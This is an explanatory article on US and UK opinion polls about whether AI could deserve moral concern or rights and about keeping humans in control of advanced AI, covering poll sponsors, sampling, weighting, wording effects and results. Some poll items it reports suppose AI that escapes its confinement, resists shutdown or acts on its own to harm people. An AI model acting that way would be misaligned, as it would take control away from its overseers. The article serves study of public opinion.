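# Public opinion polls on the moral status of AI and on human control of advanced AI

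## What do these polls ask, and how should their percentages be read?

Most opinion surveys about the long-term future of artificial intelligence (AI) cover one of two topics. The first is whether an AI system could ever matter morally for its own sake, and how people ought to treat it if it did. The second is whether people should keep control of very powerful AI, and whether companies should build it at all. The main source on the first topic is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of US adults, which began in 2021. Most polling on the second dates from 2023 or later.

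An entity has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Someone who smashes a chair may wrong its owner, but not the chair. Surveys measure moral concern, which is how much respondents say an entity's treatment matters; they cannot measure moral status itself. Many philosophers tie moral status to sentience, the capacity to have positive and negative experiences. Legal personhood, by contrast, means having legal rights and duties in one's own name. Companies have it, though people do not think companies feel pain. Human control means people's ability to direct, limit, override and shut down AI systems.

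### Who runs the polls

The Sentience Institute, a small US think tank, runs AIMS and has a stake in the answers. In *Our Perspective* (2023), the institute says it hopes for a society that takes the interests of all sentient beings fully into account, and it treats legal personhood as an important means to that end.

The AI Policy Institute polls American voters about AI policy. Its founder, Daniel Colson, also runs a separate lobbying group, the AI Policy Network. *Support the AI Policy Institute for AGI preparedness polling and education*, an appeal for donations on Manifund, describes the institute's mission as channelling "public concern into effective governance", with much of its attention on the risk that humanity loses control of AI. The appeal lists two recent grants, totalling about $1.6 million, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic body. The fund had also given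 the Sentience Institute $50,000 by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Sentience Institute* page, so the leading pollsters on AI's moral status and on human control of AI share a funder but have different aims.

Two campaigning organisations also publish polls. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, wants a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that exceeds people at most or all mental tasks). The press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) announced both that campaign and a poll supporting it. ControlAI drafts bills and lobbies politicians in Britain and the United States over the danger of human extinction (ControlAI, *About Us*). It worked with the polling company YouGov on a British survey, and its *2025 Poll Results* (2025) presents the answers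 as support for measures it champions.

YouGov's interest is commercial. It sells surveys to clients and also runs polls for its own editorial staff. YouGov's *Methodology* notes that clients decide whether and how to publish the results they paid for, so YouGov vouches for the fieldwork in a client's poll but not for the selection of published results.

Academic teams form the last group. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. The team includes the philosophers David Chalmers and Jeff Sebo, who write on consciousness and on moral consideration for AI, so it also cares about the subject, though less about a particular law.

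A sponsor with a stake in a poll's results can still count the answers honestly. Its interest is more likely to affect which questions it asks and how it words them, so the exact wording deserves more attention than the headline.

### What respondents read

*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) gave respondents three definitions. "Robots/AIs" meant any intelligent entity made by humans, with or without a body, present or future, such as robots, virtual copies of human brains and problem-solving computer programs. Sentience was "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences", such as happiness and suffering. A sentient robot or AI was one with this capacity. Respondents saw these definitions at the start and again on every page that used the terms.

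Most of the moral questions concern *sentient* robots or AIs, so they are hypothetical for anyone who thinks none exist. A person can be certain that today's chatbots feel nothing and still agree that torturing a sentient AI would be wrong. The word "sentient" also affects the results. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reported that in 2023, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AIs and 27% for AIs in general. The wording may also influence answers. Pauketat and colleagues conceded that their questionnaire probably implied that sentient AI is possible, and that some respondents may have misunderstood terms they left undefined, such as "welfare" and "moral circle" (the boundary around the entities that people think deserve moral consideration).

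Pollsters differ a good deal in how much they explain their terms. The Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* notes that respondents forecast the arrival of "artificial superintelligence" without being given a definition. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, first gave people a long description of "superhuman AI", with examples such as outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI systems. Dreksler and colleagues asked about "subjective experience", a broader concept than sentience because it includes perceiving as well as feeling. A machine that saw colours but felt neither pleasure nor pain would have subjective experience without being sentient.

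### Panels, quotas and weighting

Nearly all these surveys draw on online panels, pools of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, usually for a small reward. Any adult can join YouGov's panel, but YouGov chooses whom to invite to each survey. Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research centre that uses YouGov, describes one way of choosing, called matching. YouGov draws a random sample from a list that represents the whole population. For each person in that sample, it then interviews a panel member who resembles them on traits recorded in consumer and voter databases.

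For AIMS, the research company Ipsos recruits people from several panels, using quotas for age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. The sample never matches the population exactly, so the researchers weight it, counting some respondents more than others. In the 2021 wave, women were 54% of the sample but 52% of the population. To correct for gender alone, each woman would count as 52/54, or about 0.96 of a person, and each man as 48/46, or about 1.04. Correcting for one trait can upset the balance of another, so a procedure called raking adjusts for each trait in turn, repeatedly, until the sample matches the population on all of them.

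The AI Policy Institute's target is likely voters, not all adults, and it weights by 2024 presidential vote as well as by demographic traits.

"Nationally representative" therefore means only that the weighted sample here resembles the country on the traits the pollster picked. It does not mean that every adult had a known chance of selection, which a random sample requires. Most AI surveys do not start from random recruitment, though some do, including the one in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). People who volunteer for panels may differ from everyone else in ways that no census records, and Gallup points out that volunteer panels miss people without internet access.

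*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares answers to the 2024 AIMS questions from 1,099 people on the usual Ipsos panels and 1,510 people on Prolific, a recruitment site popular with academics. The Prolific sample was recruited using the site's "Representative Sample" option. The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the items. Support for banning sentient AI was 66% in the Ipsos sample and 57% in the Prolific sample. More weighting would not have closed the gap, because the traits in the researchers' model, including age, politics and exposure to AI, explained only about 4% of the difference in moral concern. The Ipsos sample matches the census on more traits, which is a reason to prefer it, but it also consists of volunteers, so comparing the two gives little indication of the true level of support.

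*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that the AI Policy Institute paid YouGov in 2023 to repeat a set of the institute's questions, and that YouGov's results closely matched its own. This offers some reassurance about the institute's panels, but YouGov's panel is also made up of volunteers, so the comparison would not reveal any bias common to volunteers.

### The margin of error

Suppose that a share *p* of the population holds some view, and that a pollster interviews *n* people at random. If the pollster did this many times, the results would scatter around *p* with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about 95% of them would fall within 1.96 standard errors. The scatter is widest when opinion splits evenly, so pollsters set *p* at 0.5. For 1,100 people:

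1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,100) = 1.96 × 0.0151 ≈ 0.030

The margin of error for a single result is 3 percentage points either way, the figure that Anthis and colleagues give for AIMS. For the difference between two separate surveys of this size, the margin is about 4 points.

Weighting increases the margin of error, because a sample in which some people count more than others carries less information than an unweighted sample of the same size. Statisticians express this loss as a "design effect" and divide the sample size by it. For AIMS in 2021 the design effect was 1.308, so the 1,232 respondents gave about as much information as 942 unweighted ones, and the margin rises to 3.2 points.

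Pollsters differ in whether and how they adjust the margin of error for weighting. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a margin of 4.2 points for 1,007 likely voters, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reports 4.7 points for 1,004. The simple formula, which ignores weighting, gives 3.1 points for both. If weighting accounts for the difference, those samples are about as precise as simple random samples of roughly 540 and 435 people. Bryson Gillette's margin of 2.2 points for 2,000 people matches the simple formula, so its poll looks more precise than the other two partly because the margin leaves out the effect of weighting.

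All of these margins of error are best read as minimums. The formula assumes random selection, which volunteer panels lack, and Gallup cites a warning from the American Association for Public Opinion Research that margins of error for such panels have limited value. YouGov says the margin leaves out errors caused by question wording, differences in who likes taking surveys, and respondents who want to look good.

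### Three ways of putting a question

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll uses all three common question formats. An agree-disagree question presents one statement, such as "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." A support-oppose question describes a policy, often with a line each on what supporters and critics say, and asks whether respondents support or oppose it. A forced-choice question presents two policies and asks respondents to pick one or say they are unsure.

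Agree-disagree questions are open to acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Agreeing is polite and takes less thought than finding an objection. Pollsters usually check for this by giving half the sample the opposite statement and comparing agreement with it to disagreement with the original. In the June poll, all three agree-disagree statements on control favour more control, so acquiescence would inflate agreement with all three. One of them also combines two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it, so respondents cannot accept the first and reject the second.

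AIMS relies heavily on this format, and Pauketat and colleagues named acquiescence as a possible explanation for their 2021 results. They were reassured that respondents also endorsed less kind statements, such as that AIs should be subservient to humans. This is some evidence that people weren't only trying to sound nice, but it doesn't rule out acquiescence, since someone who agrees with everything would endorse both kinds of statement. Agreement also varied widely between statements, which acquiescence alone wouldn't explain: 75% said that sentient AIs deserve respect, but only 48% would include them in the moral circle. Comparisons between AIMS statements are more reliable than the percentage who agreed with any one of them.

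Forced-choice questions prevent respondents from simply agreeing with a proposal, but support for a policy then depends on the alternative offered. In the June poll, 63% chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI when the alternative was no regulation, and 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. The descriptions of the options can also affect the choice. Under the "no regulation" option, users were answerable for illegal acts, and the description included no benefit of leaving companies alone, whereas the description of the safety measures included preventing bioweapons.

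### People with no opinion

Many people have no view on whether a machine could suffer, and a pollster has to decide what to do with them. Take an invented survey of 1,000 people:

| Answer | People | Share of everyone | Share of those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 300 | 30% | 37.5% |
| Disagree | 500 | 50% | 62.5% |
| No opinion | 200 | 20% | left out |

The percentage who agree can be correctly calculated from all respondents or only from those who gave an opinion. AIMS uses the second method for its agree-disagree results and counts "somewhat agree" as agreement. The AI Policy Institute keeps "not sure" answers in the total. Multiplying an AIMS figure by the proportion who gave an opinion converts it to a share of all respondents. In 2021, an average of 17% gave no opinion on the statements about how to treat sentient AIs, so the 48% who would include them in the moral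 circle were probably nearer 40% of all respondents. At that rate, an AIMS result has to pass 60% to represent a majority of all respondents.

Leaving people with no opinion out of the percentages amounts to assuming that, if pressed, they would divide as the others did. Some might, but on a question this unfamiliar, others may still have no opinion.

The polls also use different response scales. AIMS uses a six-point agreement scale with no midpoint, so a lukewarm respondent must lean one way or choose "no opinion". Dreksler and colleagues used five points with a neutral middle, plus "I don't know". Someone who leans slightly towards agreement could count towards the percentage who agree in AIMS but choose the neutral option in the other survey.

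## How much moral concern do people express for sentient AI?

The Sentience Institute has published results from three main waves of AIMS. It surveyed 1,232 US adults in November and December 2021, 1,169 in April and May 2023, and 1,099 in November and December 2024. A supplementary survey in 2023 also had 1,099 respondents. The 2024 results came out in February 2026. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions a 2025 wave but gives no figures from it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so only the 2021 wave measured opinion before chatbots became popular.

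### From respect to legal rights

In 2023, Anthis and colleagues found wide agreement with mild statements about sentient AIs and much less agreement with demanding ones. The last column of the table converts their percentages into rough shares of all respondents, assuming that 17% had no opinion, as in 2021.

| Statement about sentient AIs | Agree, of those with an opinion | Agree, of everyone (estimate) |
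|---|---|---|
| They deserve respect | 71.1% | 59% |
| Welfare standards should protect them | 57.5% | 48% |
| They belong in the moral circle | 44.6% | 37% |
| They should have legal rights | 37.7% | 31% |

Only respect keeps a clear majority in the last column. A likely explanation is that respecting a sentient AI requires nothing in particular of anyone, whereas legal rights would bind companies and courts. The 2021 answers fit this explanation too. Pauketat and colleagues found more support for safeguards in research on sentient AIs than opposition to reprogramming them without their consent. Wording may explain some of that difference, since people may not think "consent" applies to a machine.

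The explanation fits the moral circle results less well. Including sentient AI in the moral circle doesn't require a law or a budget, yet it drew less support than welfare standards, which would. The unfamiliar phrase may have put some respondents off, but that can't be the whole reason, because AIMS used the same phrase for animals and the environment, and respondents were far more willing to include both.

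Sentience makes a moderate difference. About 38% supported legal rights for sentient robots and AIs, compared with 26.8% when the statement covered all robots and AIs. Most people with an opinion would therefore withhold legal rights even from an AI they had been told could suffer.

Before the 2021 wave, Pauketat and colleagues publicly registered a predicted range for each result, with 80% confidence that the result would fall within it. Respondents showed more moral consideration for sentient AIs than the team had expected. The institute has called the results "surprisingly high" ever since, but that is relative to its own forecasts, and concern was low compared with concern for animals. Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with survey statements, may also have contributed to the surprise if the team was predicting only what people believed.

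### Concern for different kinds of AI

AIMS also asks how much moral concern people have for eleven kinds of AI. Exact digital copies of human brains receive the most concern and characters in video games the least. In 2021, concern tended to be higher for the kinds of AI that respondents saw as more closely connected to humans.

People's moral concern for an AI may depend as much on how human it seems as on how likely it is to feel. In 2023, Pauketat and colleagues found no significant difference in moral concern between exact digital copies of animals and human-like robots that work in shops. Animal-like companion robots received about the same level of concern as both. Yet an exact copy of a dog's brain seems more likely to be sentient than a shop robot, since dogs can suffer and the robot might have little more than a face and a voice.

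The kind of AI matters less than these rankings might suggest. It accounted for about 5% of the variation in respondents' answers in 2023, by a standard measure of effect size. When respondents judged whether sentient AIs, animals and the environment belonged in the moral circle, the entity being judged accounted for about 25% of the variation.

### Did concern rise between 2021 and 2023?

Anthis and colleagues reported that moral concern for AI increased significantly over these two years, and Pauketat repeated the claim in 2026. The claim is true of one measure, the index that averages concern across the eleven kinds of AI. Responses to general statements about sentient AIs did not change significantly, and several shifted toward less concern. Agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect fell from 74.9% to 71.1%, and agreement that they belong in the moral circle fell from 48.3% to 44.6%,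 both within the 4-point margin of error for comparing two such surveys.

The institute's first report on the 2023 wave supports a narrower claim. Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 items and indices across the two waves. At the usual 5% threshold, about five would look significant even if nothing had changed, so the team applied a stricter test, which nine passed. Of the changes named in the report, only one is about a particular kind of AI, an increase in concern for animal-like companion robots.

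The increase in perceived mind in existing AIs also passed the stricter test, but mostly because more people credited them with analytical thinking. It is natural to conclude this after using ChatGPT, and it doesn't imply anything about whether a machine can feel. The 2021 and 2023 waves therefore show somewhat more concern for some kinds of AI and more respect for their reasoning, but they don't show that the public became more willing to protect sentient AI.

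By 2024 the average respondent was close to neutral. AIMS combines six statements about the treatment of sentient AIs into an index from 1 to 7, with 4 as the midpoint. Pauketat and colleagues report an average of 3.98. People with no opinion count as a 4, which pulls the average towards the middle.

### Do people think AI is already sentient?

In 2023, 18.8% of AIMS respondents said that some robots or AIs were already sentient, and 39.0% were not sure. The 2024 figures were almost the same, at 17% and 38%, despite 18 months of rapid progress in chatbots. Also in 2024, 35% said that sentient AI was possible, 25% said it was not, and 40% were not sure.

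People's predictions about sentient AI depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2021, Pauketat and colleagues found respondents split between yes, no and "not sure" when asked whether AI could ever be sentient. When asked how likely sentient AI was within 100 years, most thought it likely. When asked to guess the number of years, most of those who thought it would ever happen guessed 20 or fewer. Asking for a number encourages people to assume that AI will become sentient, and it gives those who are unsure no obvious way to say so.

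YouGov (2025) asked 3,516 US adults how likely it was that some AI systems would "eventually develop consciousness". The six answer options received 10%, 17%, 28%, 12%, 8% and 25%. In *Artificial Intelligence poll results*, YouGov's options for a similar question about intelligence began with "It already is", "Very likely" and "Somewhat likely". If the consciousness question used the same order, 10% thought some AI was already conscious, another 45% thought AI consciousness was likely, and the final 25% were probably unsure. The 10% would be well below the AIMS figure. One possible reason is that AIMS asks directly whether sentient AIs exist now, whereas YouGov asks about the future, so respondents would have had to notice "already" among the options.

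### Why Prolific users show less concern

The two main academic surveys to compare with AIMS both recruited their public samples through Prolific, so the 2024 comparison of Prolific users with the usual Ipsos sample is important. Among many differences, Pauketat and colleagues found that Prolific users expressed less moral concern for AI, perceived less mind in it and felt less threatened by it. Only 11% of Prolific users thought that sentient AIs already existed, and 64% said that none did, compared with 45% of the Ipsos sample.

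The Prolific users' backgrounds suggested that they would be the more sympathetic sample, but they were not. They were more liberal, and they read and watched more about AI. In 2021, people with more exposure to stories and news about AI had shown more moral consideration on five of the six AIMS indices, though owning a robot or AI device made no significant difference.

To look for the cause, the researchers divided each gap between the samples into a part explained by measured traits and an unexplained part. They estimated how strongly traits such as age, politics and exposure to AI are associated with an attitude, then calculated how far apart the samples should be given their different make-up. On the treatment index, the Ipsos sample averaged 3.98 and the Prolific sample 3.79. The measured traits alone would have made the Prolific average about 0.23 points higher than the Ipsos average,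 so something the survey did not measure more than offset that difference.

For the index of concern for particular kinds of AI, the traits predicted a gap in the right direction but explained almost none of it. The researchers also included experiences with AI in their model, and these did not account for the Prolific users' lower concern, even though 64% of them had held a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample. Regular users may know a chatbot's failings better, which could lower their concern, but the model did not support this explanation.

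A survey that recruits participants through Prolific may therefore show less concern than AIMS would with the same question. Comparisons within such a survey, such as between AI and animals, are more reliable than comparisons of its percentages with those from AIMS.

### What AI researchers and the public expect

Dreksler and colleagues put the same questions to the public and to AI researchers. They recruited the public sample through Prolific, with quotas for sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. For the researcher sample, they emailed a random selection of people who had published in leading machine-learning venues in 2022. Of the 9,407 people the email reached, 582 (6.2%) took part. The email said the survey was about AI but did not mention consciousness, which lowers the risk that the sample overrepresents people interested in that subject. With a response rate this low, the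 respondents could still be unusual in other ways.

Half the respondents estimated the chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by certain dates, and everyone estimated the chance that no such system ever would. The table shows the median answers.

| An AI system with subjective experience will exist | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Already (May 2024) | 5% | 1% |
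| By 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Never | 25% | 10% |

The public's median estimate was 5%, but the mean was 16%, and a quarter of the public put the chance at 25% or higher. This spread helps reconcile the median with the AIMS finding that more than one in six Americans believe sentient AI exists today. It also helps explain a finding from Colombatto and Fleming (2024), cited in *AI and Consciousness* (2026), that a majority of Americans attributed at least some possibility of consciousness to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A person who thinks the chance is 5% belongs to that majority and could still answer "no" in AIMS.

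The other half of the sample named the year by which the chance would reach a given level. Both groups gave a median of 2050 for a 50% chance. The AIMS median in 2023 was five years. Some of this difference comes from method, because the AIMS figure leaves out everyone who said "never" and counts "already" as zero years. Dreksler and colleagues did not allow "never" on this question either, and they warn that this may have made the dates too early. Neither forecast is much use for predicting when such a system will arrive, but the gap between them shows how unsettled people's expectations are.

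The public was also more likely than researchers to think that some skilled work requires subjective experience. Among the public, 68% thought an AI would need it to match a skilled human therapist, compared with 43% of researchers. For a fair judge, the figures were 61% and 33%. If people keep this belief as AI systems improve at such work, more of them may conclude that the systems have experiences, but they could equally decide that therapy doesn't require experience.

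Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median was 67% for the public and 65% for researchers. The typical respondent in each group would therefore accept less than certainty, but both thresholds are far above the chance that the typical respondent gave of AI systems having subjective experience in 2024.

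### Protections, rights and duties

The survey then asked people to assume that they *were* confident and to say what such an AI should have. The percentages below combine "somewhat" and "strongly" agree, and the denominator includes people who answered "I don't know".

| An AI with subjective experience should | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cared for and protected as pets are | 55% | 48% |
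| Be respected and treated the same as other people | 49% | 43% |
| Have legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 48% | 57% |
| Have "computing rights", such as access to energy and updates | 49% | 35% |
| Have some civil and political rights | 36% | 29% |
| Act freely, outside the control of others | 33% | 29% |
| Be held accountable for its actions | 77% | 74% |
| Treat all other beings well | 85% | 81% |

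About 340 members of the public and 230 researchers rated each item, so the margins of error are at least 5 and 6 points respectively. Small differences between neighbouring rows could be sampling error, but the large differences are clear. People were much more willing to give these systems duties than freedoms, and they supported protection from harm more than political rights. AI researchers, who might understand the systems better, followed much the same pattern.

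Support for respecting AI again depends on what else the question asks people to endorse. In AIMS, 71.1% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, while in this survey 49% of the public agreed that an AI should be "respected and treated the same as other people". Equal treatment is a much larger commitment than respect. This survey's Prolific sample, neutral option and inclusion of "I don't know" answers would also lower its figure, so the difference in wording doesn't explain the whole gap.

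When Dreksler and colleagues asked whose welfare society should protect for its own sake, 43% of the public agreed that AI with subjective experience should be protected and 32% disagreed. Support was 22% for AI without subjective experience, 49% for businesses, and 91% each for animals and the environment. AI researchers gave similar answers, except that only 12% would protect AI without subjective experience. Excluding "I don't know" answers, as AIMS does, raises the public's 43% to 45%, very close to the 44.6% who would include sentient AIs in the moral circle.

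The gap between support for AI and support for animals is harder to explain away than any single percentage, because the same people answered both questions on the same scale. A tendency to agree with survey questions would raise support for both. Doubt about whether machines can feel should not matter much either, since the question is about an AI that does have experiences. Some respondents may have ignored that assumption and pictured an ordinary chatbot. Others may think that the ability to feel is only one of the reasons to protect something.

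Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, favoured the second explanation. They asked 1,061 US adults on Prolific how much the law protects the welfare of nine groups, and how much it should, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("as much as possible"). They described sentient AI as able to feel pleasure and pain.

| Group | Law protects it now (mean) | Law should protect it (mean) |
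|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 62 | 94 |
| The environment | 40 | 85 |
| Animals | 41 | 73 |
| People living more than 100 years from now | 25 | 63 |
| Sentient AI | 24 | 50 |
| Corporations | 80 | 48 |

Respondents wanted about twice as much protection for sentient AI as they thought it had. They also wanted more for every group except corporations, so the gap partly reflects a general wish for more legal protection. The average score of 50 could come from people who chose the middle of the scale because they had no firm view, or from a public divided between very high and very low scores.

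Fewer people supported giving sentient AI firmer legal standing. About 33% accepted or leaned towards the view that sentient AI includes at least some "persons" whom the law should protect, and 35% would let it bring a lawsuit in at least some cases. No other group scored lower on either question, and the next lowest on personhood was animals, at 48%. Martínez and Winter concluded that ordinary people don't regard the capacity for pleasure and pain as enough for legal rights. Liberals were more willing than conservatives to grant sentient AI protection and personhood, but the two groups did not differ significantly on lawsuits.

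The personhood figure needs careful interpretation, because Martínez and Winter suspect that lawyers and laypeople understand the word "person" differently. In a separate survey they cite, just over 6% of US law professors counted any AI as a person under the law. Their own results also suggest a difference, since three quarters of respondents said that trade unions include "persons", compared with 54% for corporations, which have long had legal personhood. Many respondents were probably thinking of a union's members rather than its legal status.

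## How strong is support for keeping humans in control of advanced AI?

Pollsters have asked whether people should be able to stop or override an AI system, whether companies should hold off building smarter-than-human AI until they can control it, and whether to slow AI development or ban parts of it. Support for being able to stop AI is consistently high, while support for a ban depends heavily on which other options respondents are given.

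### Stopping or overriding an AI system

The highest figures come from the AI Policy Institute's poll of 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. In that poll, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 6% disagreed. On a separate statement, 84% agreed that there is "a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should address it. Support for the off switch was similar among Democrats (88%) and Republicans (83%), but lower among voters under 35 (74%).

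Acquiescence bias probably inflates these figures, so a poll in another format is a useful check. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 US adults from a randomly recruited panel on 24–28 September 2026. About 8 in 10 said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China, so respondents did not simply call everything important. But about as many said it of protecting workers as of human control, so human control is one of several things most Americans want from the government.

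British opinion looks similar. In a ControlAI and YouGov survey of 2,344 UK adults on 16 and 17 January 2025, 75% supported prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment, meaning the computer systems its developers confine it to.

People can want humans to control AI without expecting them to succeed. In the supplementary AIMS survey, from May to July 2023, Anthis and colleagues found that 57.2% of those with an opinion agreed that "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems". The Sentience Institute's *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT* (2023) reported that only 27% of all respondents trusted the creators of an AI to control all its current and future versions. The trust question was more demanding, and "not sure" answers lowered its percentage. Some people may also expect governments to succeed where companies fail. Even so, the gap is a reason not to treat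 the 57.2% as confidence in the companies that build AI.

### Waiting until smarter-than-human AI is controllable

Also in the June 2026 poll, 82% of respondents agreed that companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate" that they can control them, and 8% disagreed. The statement doesn't specify what would count as a demonstration or who would judge it.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) asked about a stricter condition, scientific agreement that the technology is safe and controllable. The survey asked 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 to choose among several positions. The institute's headline figure of 64% combines people who wanted superhuman AI to wait for that agreement with people who wanted it never to exist. Bryson Gillette, the firm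 that ran the survey, reported that 30% said "never", which leaves about 34% who would allow superhuman AI once scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible.

Respondents were more permissive about "expert-level AI", which the survey described as matching skilled human experts across many tasks, than about AI that far exceeds experts. For expert-level AI, 17% said never and 40% would wait for proof of safety.

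### Slowing AI down or banning it

In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute commissioned YouGov to survey 1,118 voters. Sigal Samuel, a journalist at Vox, reported that 63% wanted regulation to aim at preventing superintelligence. In a passage that Mind Matters (2023) quotes, Samuel linked such views to growing distrust of technology executives after the harms of social media.

In the AIMS supplement that summer, 62.9% of respondents with an opinion agreed with the statement "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans" (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*). The near match with the 63% is partly a coincidence, since including people with no opinion would lower the AIMS figure. In the British poll of January 2025, 60% supported prohibiting smarter-than-human AI, 15 points fewer than supported prohibiting AI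 that could escape.

More people support slowing AI than banning it. In the AIMS supplement, 71.0% of those with an opinion agreed with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development". When asked about the pace of AI development, 48.9% of all respondents called it too fast, 30.0% called it fine, 2.5% called it too slow and 18.6% were not sure. Excluding the "not sure" answers, 60% called it too fast, 11 points below support for regulation that slows AI. Some respondents evidently supported slowing AI development without calling it too fast. They may have wanted the regulation more than the delay, or they may have been inclined to agree with any statement they were given.

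Concern about the pace has probably grown since. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% of US adults held that view in February 2026, while 16% were not sure. In September, an Associated Press and NORC poll found that 64% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. The September poll reported almost no undecided answers, so the similar percentages do not establish that opinion was unchanged between the two polls.

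Two other polls from September 2026 seem to conflict on bans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worry that AI will act on its own to harm people. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that would pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, with 63% of Republicans in favour.

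The bill's contents help reconcile the two results. Its pause would end once a new regulator had set safety rules, so AI development as a whole would continue. Its permanent ban covers systems that can both surpass human thinking and resist attempts to shut them down. A voter who wants humans to be able to shut AI down could support that ban without objecting to intelligent machines in general. The question also combined the pause with the ban, so the 68% does not measure support for either one alone.

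### How the alternative changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute's forced-choice questions give the clearest evidence that support for a ban depends on the alternative.

| Options offered in June 2026 | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | Standards 78%, no regulation 8% | 14% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% | 19% |
| Temporary ban or mandatory safety standards | Ban 21%, standards 66% | 13% |

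Both times, the ban would have outlawed building AI more powerful than today's until research showed that such systems would be safe. When the alternative was standards instead of no regulation, support for the ban fell from 73% to 26% among Democrats and from 56% to 18% among Republicans. The AI Policy Institute concluded that voters who chose the ban over no regulation were mostly rejecting the lack of rules.

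People who preferred standards to a ban were still choosing human control, because the standards would have to stop AI from evading it. They disagreed with supporters of a ban about how to keep that control. Since 82% of the sample agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI before demonstrating control, and 66% preferred standards to a ban, at least 48% must have given both answers. Those answers are compatible if people trust the standards to ensure control, or if they think AI can become much more powerful than it is today without becoming smarter than humans. But a politician who cited only the 82% could easily mistake these voters for supporters of a ban.

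The institute found a smaller shift on data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI. Support for a local ban was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when it was data centres with safety rules. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked whether people supported or opposed new data centres in their area, without stating an alternative, and 49% were opposed. That falls between the institute's two figures, as one might expect if respondents had to imagine the alternative themselves.

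The Future of Life Institute's 30% also fits this explanation. When people can choose to wait for proof of safety, far fewer choose "never" than agree with a simple statement in favour of a ban. In American polls that offer a middle option, roughly a fifth to a third of people firmly support prohibition. The range is rough because the bans differ in length and scope.

### Does it matter which side makes its case?

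The AIMS supplement tested support for the same policy when presented with different arguments. The policy was a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, which the Future of Life Institute had called for in an open letter in March 2023. One version of the question mentioned the letter's signatories and their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". Another mentioned critics, who said that AI research could bring "enormous social and economic benefits". Support for the pause was 69.1% with the signatories' argument and 65.9% with the critics' argument.

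This is good evidence that a single sentence of argument does not reverse people's views, but weaker evidence that wording hardly matters. The published method does not mention randomly splitting the sample between the two versions, so the same people apparently answered both, and people like to give consistent answers. The critics' version also included information about the letter, so it did not present the critics' case alone.

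The range is wider across separate polls. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group updated until January 2024, includes several other polls about a pause. For one of them, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 US adults.

| Poll in 2023 | Wording | Support |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, early April | Supporters' case given first | 69% |
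| YouGov, mid-April | Revised question | 58% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Both sides' cases given first | 51% |
| YouGov, June | "Some kinds of AI development" | 56% |
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, July | "Legally enforced" pause on advanced AI research | 49% |
| YouGov, August | "Some kinds of AI development" | 58% |

These polls had different samples, so wording may not account for the whole 20-point range. But opposition never rose above 25%, and many who did not support a pause were unsure. In 2023, more people supported a pause than opposed it under every wording, but whether support reached a clear majority depended on the question.

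The small effect in AIMS is consistent with the large effect in the AI Policy Institute's poll. In both AIMS versions, respondents who rejected the pause were choosing to let development continue. In the June 2026 poll, those who rejected the ban were choosing no regulation in one question and mandatory standards in the other. Offering a better alternative seems to change people's answers more than presenting an argument does.

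### Do the sponsors explain the results?

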